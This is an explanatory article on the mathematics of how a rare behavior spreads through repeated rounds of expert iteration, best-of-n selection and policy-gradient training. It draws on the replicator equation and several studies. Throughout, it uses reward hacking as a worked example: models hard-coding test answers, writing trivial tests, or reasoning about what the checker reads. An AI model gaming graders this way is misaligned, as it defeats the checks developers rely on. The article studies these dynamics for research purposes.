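# How a rare behavior can spread over repeated rounds of expert iteration

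## The generate, filter and retrain loop

Expert iteration trains an AI model on a selection of its own outputs. The model generates many answers to a set of problems, an automatic check discards the ones that fail, and further training on the rest makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Each pass through these steps is called a round, and the retrained model generates the answers for the next one. Developers of language models use the method mainly for tasks where a program can check the answers, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests, because they can then get training data without anyone writing solutions by hand. A single round is often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

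The check selects whole answers, including their style, method and habits of reasoning as well as their results. If answers with a certain habit pass more often than answers without it, the habit becomes more common in the training data than it was in the model's output, and the next round starts with a model trained on that data. Biologists describe the spread of a favored gene through a population in much the same way.

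### One round, step by step

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a small version of this loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet been trained on the puzzles used. Each puzzle asks the model to take the integers in some range, apply a few filters and transformations, and report a count, sum or median. Every puzzle has one correct integer answer.

Chaudhry first gave the model 100 prompts (a prompt is the text a model responds to, here one puzzle) and sampled 192 answers to each, 19,200 in all. The answers to one prompt differ because a language model is a policy, which means it assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. Each generated answer is drawn from that distribution.

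A verifier, a program that checks answers, then filtered the answers by comparing the final integer in each one with the correct integer. It did not check the reasoning, but it automatically failed any answer that reached 4,352 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Removing failures and exact duplicates left 7,961 answers, called the kept set. These covered 95 of the 100 prompts, but only 595 came from the 34 hardest puzzles, which the model had solved at most once in eight earlier tries.

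The last step was fine-tuning, which trained the model further on the kept set alone, by maximum likelihood. This adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) over all tokens in the kept answers, which raises the probability of those answers.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the exact target of this step for a version of the loop called ReST-EM. Let r(x,y) be 1 if answer y to problem x passes and 0 if it fails. The ideal result of one round is a new policy proportional to r(x,y) · p(y|x), where p is the old policy. This removes the failing answers and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Two passing answers keep their old odds relative to each other, even if one passed by luck. Real fine-tuning uses a finite sample and usually falls short of this target.

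Repeating the loop, with each retrained model generating the next batch of answers, improves a model more than running one larger round. In a follow-up, Chaudhry took the 73 prompts that the base model solved sometimes but not always, and compared two ways of generating 192 answers per prompt. After one large round, the model solved 66.9% of test puzzles, no better than the 67.3% it solved before training. After three rounds of 64 answers each, with the later two drawn from the retrained model, it solved 70.1%. The difference of 3.2 points is uncertain, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.2, but Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern on competition mathematics, where one round with triple the answers reached 40.3% and a third ordinary round reached 41.9%.

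### Shares, pass rates and pass@k

A behavior's share, p, is the fraction of sampled answers that show it, and its pass rate is the probability that such an answer gets through the filter. About 41% of all the answers in Chaudhry's large draw ended up in the kept set. A behavior whose answers pass at a higher rate than the others makes up a larger share of the kept set than of the sampled answers.

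A third measure, pass@k, concerns the model's ability at the task. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If the model solves a problem with probability q on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1−q)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1−q)^k.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), one programming problem had q = 0.9 and another had q = 0.005. A single try almost never solves the second problem, but at least one of 100 tries does about 39% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, the model Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. In practice q is unknown, and putting an observed success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and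 compute the chance that a random choice of k from the n would include a success: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Pass@1 is an average, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely at larger k. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 99.9%, while the second stays at 50%.

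This is why researchers, including Singh and colleagues, often read pass@k as a sign of output diversity, meaning how varied a model's answers to the same prompt are. More direct measures include counts of distinct answers or solution methods, and entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. These measures can give different results. A model may produce a hundred different wrong answers, which raises the count of distinct answers but not pass@k, or it may word one method in a hundred ways, which adds distinct responses but not distinct methods.

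### From board games to language models

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which trained a program to play the board game Hex. The "expert" was a tree search, which plays out thousands of continuations before choosing a move. The "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict the expert's choice without searching. The trained network then guided the search, which made the search a better expert for the next round. The network alone played about as well as the plain search it had imitated, and the search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games.

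Expert iteration on language models mostly doesn't use a search tree. Filtered samples from the model itself serve as the expert. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on arithmetic and word problems, kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and retrained the model on it. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums right on numbers of one to five digits. Failed attempts add nothing to the training data, so progress stops when the model solves no new problems. To get around this, they showed the model the correct answer to each problem it failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. Meta used a related method to tune its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. A reward model trained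 on human preferences scored several answers to each prompt, and the top-scoring answer went into the training data.

Developers still use the loop, often alongside policy-gradient training, the form of reinforcement learning that updates the model after every batch in proportion to how much better than average each answer scored. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how ByteDance's Seed group combined the two. After each stretch of reinforcement learning on its vision-language model, the group collected new hard prompts and added the latest model's verified correct answers to the fine-tuning data used to start the next version. The released model had been through four such rounds. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a single round that generated four candidate answers per query and filtered them down to about a million examples. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes two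 rounds on a language agent, whose score on turn-by-turn work rose from 51.5% to 68.5%.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), one of the fullest recent accounts of the loop, trained models to write programs along with formal specifications, which are precise mathematical statements of what a program must do. An attempt passed if the file compiled, the tests ran correctly and other language models acting as judges approved it. A failed attempt could be repaired up to 8 times, or 16 in the last round of the loop. Over three rounds, 4,960 of 12,225 attempts were accepted. The first two rounds used the same model, and only the third used one trained on their results, so for a behavior that must pass from one model to the next to grow, this was closer to two rounds than three.

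### Where the versions differ

The same loop leaves its designers several choices, and a rare behavior's prospects depend on them.

| Version | Answers per prompt | Successes kept per prompt | Starting point of each retraining | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues | 1, plus a hinted retry after failure | 1 | Original model | 16 on arithmetic, 36 on word problems |
| Singh and colleagues | 32 or 64 | Up to 10 | Base model | Up to 3 |
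| Chaudhry, repeated version | 64 | All, without duplicates | Last checkpoint | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 attempt per task, with repairs | Up to 3 per task | Base model | 3 |

Whether a rare behavior appears at all depends on how many answers the model generates per prompt and how it chooses each token. Zelikman and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, so their model would hardly ever show a behavior that appears once in a thousand random samples.

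Limiting the number of successful answers kept per prompt changes which prompts the training data comes from. Without a limit, easy prompts dominate, as they did in the set Chaudhry kept. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten answers per problem for this reason. Removing duplicates matters most for short or formulaic answers, because it reduces fifty identical copies to one but keeps all fifty long solutions if their wording differs.

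Retraining can continue from the last checkpoint (a saved state of the model) or restart from the original model. Zelikman and colleagues restarted to avoid overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Designers can also mix in data from earlier rounds. Wang and colleagues trained on all data accumulated so far, and Anthony and colleagues had already tried this because generating new expert moves took a lot of computation. Both choices affect how much of one round's selection carries over to the next.

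### Behaviors the filter cannot see

A filter tests only what its designers thought to test. One of the benchmarks that Zelikman and colleagues used has five answer options per question, so a blind guess passes a fifth of the time and its reasoning goes into the training data. Reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task, is a worse case of the same weakness. Wang and colleagues list several forms from the reinforcement learning that followed their three rounds. For example, a program can check for the test inputs and return stored answers, or a test can consist of the word "true" and pass whatever the code does. They wrote rules to catch these tricks and gave the stored-answer kind a reward of zero. Even so, special-cased or copied tests made up 0.17% of the larger model's specification attempts and 0.08% of the smaller one's.

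Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting to obtain it. It can lead to hacking, but it is not the same thing. On Chaudhry's puzzles, a model might reason that the checker reads only the final integer and fails anything too long, and so decide to finish early and state the number plainly. If the number is right, the answer contains no hack, and the verifier can't distinguish it from an answer whose reasoning dealt only with the puzzle. A model can also hack without this reasoning, out of a habit that happened to be rewarded in training.

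Suppose one answer in a thousand contains reasoning about the grading. A sample of 19,200 answers would include about 19 of these. If they pass the filter at the average rate, about eight are kept, and they still make up about one in a thousand of the kept answers. If they pass more often than the rest, their share of the kept answers is higher, and the retrained model may produce such answers more often in the next round.

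## The arithmetic of spreading from one in a thousand

An ideal version of expert iteration shows how fast a favored behavior could spread. In this version, the model generates unlimited answers, so chance plays no part, and retraining reproduces the proportions in the kept set exactly. If 2% of the kept answers show a behavior, so do 2% of the retrained model's answers. Real training meets neither condition, but the ideal provides a baseline for its speed.

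### One round multiplies the odds

Let a be the pass rate of answers with the behavior and b the pass rate of all other answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand shows the behavior, a is 80% and b is 40%. Out of a million answers, 1,000 show the behavior, and 800 of those pass. Of the other 999,000, 399,600 pass. The kept set then holds 400,400 answers, and the 800 with the behavior make up 0.2% of them, twice the original share. In general, a share of p becomes

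p′ = pa / (pa + (1−p)b).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of answers with the behavior for each answer without it, or p/(1−p). Filtering multiplies the first number by a and the second by b, so

p′/(1−p′) = (a/b) · p/(1−p).

The ratio a/b is the behavior's advantage, w. It does not depend on p, so each round multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the behavior is rare or common, and after t rounds the odds are w^t times their starting value. The share grows by nearly a factor of w per round while it is small, and by a smaller factor as it gets larger. With w = 2, it goes from 0.1% to 3.1% in the first five rounds, and then to 6%, 11%, 20%, 34% and 51% in the next five.

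| Advantage w | Share after 3 rounds | Rounds to a majority | Rounds to 99% | Highest b that allows this w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.13% | 73 | 121 | 91% |
| 1.5 | 0.34% | 18 | 29 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.79% | 10 | 17 | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 5 | 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 3 | 5 | 10% |

These numbers come from the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which rise by ln w every round. A share of 0.1% has log-odds of about −6.9 and a share of 50% has log-odds of zero, so reaching a majority takes 6.9/ln w rounds, rounded up. Going from 50% to 99% takes another 4.6/ln w rounds.

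The last column of the table follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 100%. If ordinary answers pass at rate b, then w can be at most 1/b. The 41% pass rate in Chaudhry's large draw caps the advantage of any rare behavior at about 2.4. At that cap, a behavior that starts at 0.1% would need eight rounds to reach a majority. After three rounds, the length of several of the published runs, it would reach only about 1.4%. A filter that ordinary answers rarely pass allows much faster growth. The cap also falls as the model gets better at the task, because b rises.

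The table assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. That is plausible if each round uses new prompts and the behavior helps as much on them as on the old ones. The assumption fails if the model memorizes the right answers to a fixed set of prompts, since answers without the behavior would soon pass as often as answers with it.

### Keeping the best of several answers

Some versions of the loop, such as Meta's tuning of Llama 2, use best-of-n selection, which keeps only the top-ranked of n answers to each prompt. If an answer with the behavior always outranks an answer without it, the kept answer lacks the behavior only when all n answers lack it, which has probability (1−p)^n. The behavior's share therefore rises from p to 1 − (1−p)^n in the next round.

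*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. It uses the fact that choosing the best of n answers from a model that already produces best-of-n answers is the same as choosing the best of n² from the original model. After t rounds, the result equals a single best-of-n^t selection, so the behavior's share is 1 − (1−p)^(n^t). With n = 4 and a starting share p of 0.1%, the share after each of six rounds is 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.2%, 23%, 64% and 98%.

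The fifth round is equivalent to picking the best of 1,024 answers from the original model, and a one-in-a-thousand behavior will usually turn up among that many. But five rounds of picking the best of four need only 20 answers per prompt, because each round samples from a model already trained on the previous round's picks. Sessa and colleagues repeat a small selection for much the same reason, since sampling directly from the best of a very large n takes too much computation.

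Best-of-n also completes the spread faster than a pass-or-fail filter with the same initial gain. With a constant w of 4, the share after six rounds would be 80% instead of 98%. The difference arises because best-of-n compares answers within each batch. While the behavior is rare, most ordinary answers are compared only with other ordinary answers, and the odds of the behavior grow about fourfold per round. Once the behavior is common, an ordinary answer is selected only if the other three answers in its batch also lack the behavior, which rarely happens, and the odds grow 33-fold between the fifth and sixth rounds.

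However, always ranking top is a strong condition. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact distribution that best-of-n produces, and the probability of any single answer can grow at most n-fold. When ties are rare, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer that beats a fraction u of the model's other answers by about n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, a top answer becomes four times as likely and a median answer half as likely, and an answer has to beat about 63% of the others to become more likely at all. A rare behavior whose answers are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking would at first grow 1.9-fold per round, less than half the maximum.

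### The replicator equation

Biologists use the same arithmetic for genes. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, writes the discrete replicator equation as

x_i′ = x_i · f_i / f̄,

where x_i is the share of type i in a population, f_i is its fitness, meaning its rate of reproduction, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. For expert iteration the types are kinds of answer, and fitness is the pass rate. With only two types, the equation reduces to the formula for p′ above.

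When there are more than two types of answer, a type spreads only while its pass rate is above the average, which changes from round to round. Suppose 98.9% of answers are ordinary and pass 40% of the time, 1% show a behavior with a 60% pass rate, and 0.1% show another with an 80% pass rate. The 60% behavior spreads at first and reaches 22% of answers after ten rounds. By then the 80% behavior has raised the average pass rate above 60%, and after 20 rounds the 60% behavior is back down to 3% of answers. A behavior that spreads early in training may therefore disappear later.

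Field and laboratory data from biology roughly follow the straight line in log-odds that the formula predicts. *Drosophila Adaptation to Viral Infection through Defensive Symbiont Evolution* tracked variants of *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that fruit flies inherit from their mothers, in fly populations exposed to a virus. The log-odds of the more protective variants rose by about 0.26 per generation, which multiplies their odds by about 1.3 each time. By generation 20, one group of variants had completely replaced the others.

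*Incorporating genetic selection into individual-based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* (Hastings, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) applies the formula to drug resistance in malaria parasites. In its example, resistant parasites start at a share of 0.01% and have a 7% advantage per generation. They take about 68 generations to reach 1% and another 68 to reach half. Surveys of a reasonable size would miss them for much of that time. Hastings and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the slope of the log-odds over a short period when the gene is common enough to count, then extrapolating backward. The same method could work for a behavior in a language model, but it assumes that the advantage is the same at low and high shares, which is not true under best-of-n selection.

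The kept set can also be read as an application of Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence. The behavior's share in the kept set is the probability that an answer shows the behavior, given that it passed. In Harper's comparison of the two formulas, a type's old share corresponds to the prior probability and its fitness to the likelihood. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) cautions against reading too much into this similarity, since many systems of proportional growth have the same form without inferring anything.

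Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, connected the speed of selection to variation. His fundamental theorem holds that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. The version for rounds of filtering is that the average pass rate m rises by the variance of the pass rates divided by m, or

m′ − m = p(1−p)(a−b)² / m.

This gain is tiny while the behavior is rare, because nearly all answers then have the same pass rate. With a = 80% and b = 40%, the first round raises the average pass rate from 40.04% to 40.08%. After five rounds the average is 41.2%, although the behavior is 31 times as common as at the start. The average reaches 60% only after ten rounds. Developers who tracked only the pass rate would have little reason to notice the behavior in the first half of its spread.

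### Repeated retraining on curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove results of this kind for a more general filter in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example is an image generator that offers several pictures, from which the user picks one. The picked pictures end up in the next generator's training data. In their model, the generator draws K samples and a user chooses one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the sample's reward. The next generator learns the distribution of the chosen samples exactly. The relevant results here are those for a generator trained only on chosen samples, because mixing original data back in limits how far the process can go.

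The probability of any sample can grow by at most a factor of K in one round. As K becomes very large, the new probability approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r],

where E[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current generator's samples. This is the replicator equation with e^r as the fitness. Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of it give the same distribution as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on human preferences, with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Each additional round weakens that penalty.

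They also prove a relative of Fisher's theorem for any K. The average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^{r*},

where r* is the highest reward within the starting model's reach. The average therefore keeps rising until the variance is gone and every sample earns the top reward. If the starting model gives top-reward samples some positive probability, the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to those samples.

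That last result limits how far a behavior can spread. Suppose 80% of the answers with some behavior earn the top reward, against 40% of the others. A behavior that starts at 0.1% of answers then levels off at 0.2%, because eventually only top-reward answers are left. A pass-or-fail filter on one fixed prompt would reach 0.2% in a single round, since it removes every failing answer at once and leaves later rounds nothing to remove. The odds keep multiplying only if answers without the behavior keep failing more often on new prompts, or if the reward favors the behavior itself.

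Ferbach and colleagues demonstrate the second case with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained an image generator on it, then in each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The reward was five times the probability, according to a separate classifier, that the image showed an airplane. After ten rounds, almost all the images were airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely, so no class was favored by design. The classes still became unequal in size, apparently because the classifier's confidence is higher for some kinds of image than others. This run is closer to the case of a rare behavior in a language model, which would spread because it happens to correlate with what the filter measures. But each class began at roughly a tenth of the images, so the run provides little evidence about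 behaviors that start at one in a thousand.

### Starting from zero, and starting from very little

Selection can make a behavior more common, but it cannot create one, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, describes updating by this rule as natural selection without variation, because it has no equivalent of mutation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, make the practical point that, in training on correct answers, no choice of algorithm will help if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer.

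Language models almost never assign exactly zero probability to a piece of text, so in the ideal model nearly any behavior starts with some probability that can grow. Starting from a very low probability adds surprisingly few rounds. With w = 2, a behavior that begins at one in a thousand needs 10 rounds to reach a majority, compared with 20 for one in a million and 30 for one in a billion. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3/ln w rounds. In a real run with a few thousand answers per round, the greater obstacle is that a one-in-a-billion behavior will almost certainly never be sampled.

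With perfect copying, rarity matters little because each round adds ln w to the behavior's log-odds, whatever its share. If the behavior occurs in just 0.2% of the kept answers, retraining continues until the model produces it 0.2% of the time. The result is very different if training stops after a small step.

### Growth under policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient training takes one such small step per batch. The simplest case is a model with a single parameter θ, the log-odds of the behavior. Its average pass rate is pa + (1−p)b, and plain gradient ascent raises θ in proportion to how steeply that average climbs with θ. Since a small increase in θ raises p by p(1−p) times as much,

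dθ/dt = (a−b) · p(1−p), and so dp/dt = (a−b) · [p(1−p)]².

The factor p(1−p) comes in twice. Answers with a rare behavior are a small part of each batch, so they contribute little to the gradient. Then the resulting change in θ has little effect on the share, because the share is so close to zero. The continuous form of the replicator equation has the factor only once:

dp/dt = (a−b) · p(1−p).

Solving both equations from a starting share p gives the time to reach one half. Under the replicator equation it is ln((1−p)/p) divided by a−b, or about 6.9/(a−b) from one in a thousand. Under plain gradient ascent it is

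[(1−2p)/(p(1−p)) + 2 ln((1−p)/p)] / (a−b),

or about 1,013/(a−b). The first term is close to 1/p when p is small, so a behavior ten times as rare takes almost ten times as long. These units of time depend on the learning rate and are not rounds or training steps. In a real network many parameters affect the same behavior and the optimizer rescales their gradients, so the comparison is about how the waiting time depends on rarity, and the absolute numbers shouldn't be carried over.

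Mei and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show how much the starting probabilities can matter, even with exact gradients and only three actions. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When these were swapped, the policy first moved toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

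Popular algorithms such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) lie between these extremes. GRPO generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When passes are rare, the standard deviation is small, so the division makes the updates larger. Davis and Recht express the difference between the algorithms in terms of what each one maximizes as a function of s, the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. Plain policy gradient (the classic REINFORCE algorithm) maximizes s itself, rejection sampling maximizes approximately log s, and GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of √s. All three objectives are highest when every answer is correct, so they differ in how training gets there.

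*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) compares the weights that these objectives put on a prompt: 1 for plain policy gradient, 1/√(s(1−s)) for GRPO and 1/s for log s. At a success rate of one in a thousand, these weights are 1, about 32 and 1,000. The paper also proves that the gradient of log s is an average over the successful answers alone, which is why training on a filtered set follows that gradient. In an experiment that trained an image classifier by reward alone, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from low initial pass rates. An otherwise similar method that divided by the number of successes instead of the number of samples came close to ordinary supervised training once it had enough samples.

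Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn GRPO into a differential equation of the replicator kind. They write it for correct and incorrect answers under an imperfect checker, but only the two pass rates enter, so it applies equally to answers with and without a behavior:

dp/dt = (a−b) · [p(1−p)]² / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If every answer with the behavior passes and no other answer does, σ equals √(p(1−p)), and the exponent falls from 2 to 3/2. The time to a majority then grows like 1/√p, as the middle row shows.

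| Dynamics, if only the behavior passes (a = 1, b = 0) | dp/dt | Time to a majority from 0.1% | From 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | p(1−p) | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO | [p(1−p)]^(3/2) | 63 | 200 |
| Plain gradient ascent | [p(1−p)]² | 1,013 | 10,017 |

But if the model is already decent at its task, b is well above zero, and most of GRPO's benefit for a rare behavior disappears. The standard deviation depends on the overall pass rate, which the behavior barely affects while it is rare. With a = 80% and b = 40%, σ stays close to 0.49 throughout. Dividing by it roughly halves the time to a majority, from about 2,530 units to 1,240, but the time still grows like 1/p.

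The log objective has the same weakness if training takes only small steps. A prompt that ordinary answers solve 40% of the time gets a weight of about 2.5, not 1,000, however rare the behavior is. In the one-parameter model with p = 0.1% and w = 2, the gradient toward the kept set starts at about 0.001, while the log-odds must rise by 0.69 for the model to match that set. Rarity is unimportant in the ideal model because retraining continues until the model fully matches the kept set; filtering alone is not enough. The closer real retraining comes to a full match, the more of the advantage over policy-gradient training remains.

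Policy-gradient methods can get the multiplication back by solving a larger problem at each step. Rad and colleagues show that if each update maximizes the reward minus a penalty for distance from the current policy, it multiplies every probability by an exponential factor and then rescales them. With small steps, this becomes the plain replicator equation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, finds a similar rule for GRPO with a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model. If training fully solves the problem at each iteration, the new odds of success are the reference model's odds times an exponential factor. Because the factor applies to the reference model's odds rather than the previous iteration's, the gains don't compound as they do in expert iteration.

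Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems, with errors deliberately added to the checking of its answers. Accuracy rose when correct answers passed more often than incorrect ones, and fell when incorrect answers passed more often. This supports the equation's prediction of the direction of change, but doesn't test its prediction of how fast a rare behavior spreads.

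Their equation also gives different results for the two kinds of training when several behaviors pass equally often. Ideal filtering leaves the odds between them unchanged. Under GRPO, each behavior's share affects how fast it grows, so the most common one increases relative to the rest and a rare one falls further behind.

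## What gives a behavior an advantage across prompts

A behavior that passes the filter every time can still fail to spread. If the other answers to the same prompts pass just as often, w is 1 and the behavior's share does not change.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, put this as a rule about ties. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every answer to a prompt by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If answers y and z to prompt x earn the same reward, they get the same factor, so

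p′(y|x) / p′(z|x) = p(y|x) / p(z|x).

This rule applies both to ideal filtering and to reinforcement learning that reaches the optimum under a penalty for moving away from the starting model, however strong the penalty. Such training can raise the total probability of passing answers, but it can't change their relative probabilities on any one prompt. If a tenth of the passing answers to a prompt were hacks before training, a tenth are hacks afterwards.

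Like GRPO, plain gradient ascent breaks this rule by favoring the more common of two passing answers. Li and colleagues show that if the two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the prompt's overall pass rate is V, then ln(p₁/p₂) changes in proportion to (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V).

Under policy gradients, a rare but better behavior spreads slowly at first, which can also delay a hack. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and a hack that always works. If the hack starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first and moves to the hack only after much longer training. Ideal filtering would multiply the ratio of hacks to honest attempts by 1.25 every round, taking the hack from 0.1% of attempts to a majority in 31 rounds.

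### Easy and hard prompts

A behavior gains its advantage on prompts where other answers fail. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and answers pass 80% of the time with or without the behavior. On the other half, ordinary answers pass 1% of the time and answers with the behavior always pass. The behavior initially appears in 0.1% of answers on both halves.

On easy prompts w is 1, so the behavior's share stays the same. On hard prompts w is 100, and the share rises from 0.1% to about 9% after one round and about 91% after two, provided each round uses new prompts. Reasoning about the checker's weak points might follow this pattern. It adds little when the model can solve the puzzle anyway, but when the model can't, it could determine whether its answer passes.

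However, fine-tuning pools the kept answers from all prompts, and most of them come from easy prompts. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and 100 answers per prompt, the easy prompts yield 80,000 kept answers, of which 80 show the behavior. The hard prompts yield about 1,099, of which 100 show it. The behavior appears in 9% of the kept answers to hard prompts but only 0.22% of the pooled set.

Limiting how many answers are kept per prompt shifts this balance, because most of the answers it discards come from easy prompts. The table applies when the kept answers are chosen at random from the passing answers to each prompt.

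| Limit per prompt | Kept from easy prompts | Kept from hard prompts | Behavior's share of the pooled kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80,000 | 1,099 | 0.22% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,099 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 669 | 3.7% |

With the limit of ten that Singh and colleagues used, the behavior's odds in this example grow tenfold in a round instead of about twofold. This growth can exceed the cap of 1/b because that cap applies only when the kept set includes every passing answer. The cap would be about 2.5 here, since ordinary answers pass 40.5% of the time overall.

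The same weighting can make a behavior seem to spread even when its share of the passing answers hasn't changed on any prompt. Li and colleagues point out that training raises the pass rate most on hard prompts, so more of the passing answers come from those prompts. If hacks make up a larger part of the passing answers there, their share of all passing answers rises. In their experiment, this effect alone would have raised that share by 5.7 percentage points under pure filtering. They avoid it by computing the share on each prompt and averaging over prompts.

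The next round depends on whether the model treats the two kinds of prompt differently. If it separates them perfectly, the behavior takes over the hard prompts and stays at 0.1% on the easy ones. If it doesn't separate them at all, the behavior has the same pooled share on both. With a limit of ten, that share would reach 1% after one round and about 9% after two, even though the behavior doesn't help on easy prompts. Without a limit, it would reach only about 0.5% after two rounds.

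### How shared parameters carry a behavior between prompts

Real language models fall between these two cases. A model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive the size of this effect for a simplified model that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer with it. The log-odds between strategies depend linearly on a list of numerical features of the prompt. The overlap c between a new prompt and a training prompt measures how similar their features are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, and it can be negative. If training multiplied the odds of a strategy against its rival by M₁, M₂ and so on up to Mₙ on n training prompts, then on the new prompt it multiplies them by

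M₁^c₁ · M₂^c₂ · … · Mₙ^cₙ.

So a hundredfold gain on one hard prompt becomes a tenfold gain on a new prompt with an overlap of 0.5, even if the strategy doesn't help there.

After long training with a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the most likely strategy on a new prompt is the one that works on the most training prompts, with each weighted by its overlap with the new prompt. A strategy that works on many related prompts therefore becomes more likely than one that works on only a few, however common each was at the start. If several strategies tie for the top score, their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the starting model.

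Cheng and colleagues show that when a model is fine-tuned on one demonstration per prompt, the winning strategy is instead the one that appears most often in the demonstrations, again weighted by overlap. In expert iteration, the model generates the demonstrations itself. A rare strategy that works on every prompt could lose to a common one that works on most prompts, because few of the kept answers would contain it.

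They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems with GRPO. To compare its strategies before and after training, they sampled 16 answers from each version on each of 240 questions. About 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 original answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. The training set contained only math, so this change came from updates on other prompts. Sixteen samples can easily miss a strategy the model uses a few percent of the time, so these strategies weren't necessarily new to the model.

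Sharing across prompts can also suppress a behavior. Li and colleagues studied this on a task small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 101,706 parameters on 64 multiplication problems with factors from 2 to 9. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. In some runs, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, while in others, groups of up to all 64 problems shared one. The verifier's error rate was the same in every run.

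The hack fraction is the probability that a passing answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It started at 0.128, and the model's true accuracy started at 44%. After 400 steps of policy-gradient training, the hack fraction was 0.025 and true accuracy was 97% when each wrong answer worked on one problem. When the same wrong answer worked on all of them, the hack fraction was 0.160 and true accuracy was 84%.

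Problems where a wrong answer passes push its probability up, and problems where it fails push it down. Each push is stronger the more often the model gives that answer on that problem. Because the parameters are shared, each push affects the other problems too. A wrong answer that passes on only one problem is pushed down by the other 63, while one that passes on every problem isn't pushed down at all. In a simplified version of the mathematics, a wrong answer spreads if the share of its total probability that falls on problems where it passes exceeds the model's overall pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can spread early and decline later.

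To confirm that sharing caused the effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The hack fraction then rose by only 0.002 for each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer, compared with 0.021 for the shared network.

This trend is more reliable than the direction of change in any one setting. The average rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is within the margin of error, and the ten individual runs ended between 0.02 and 0.56. With triple the learning rate, the wrong answer that worked everywhere spread in all ten runs, and the hack fraction rose by 0.600 on average. At even higher learning rates, wrong answers that worked on only a single problem also spread, and accuracy collapsed.

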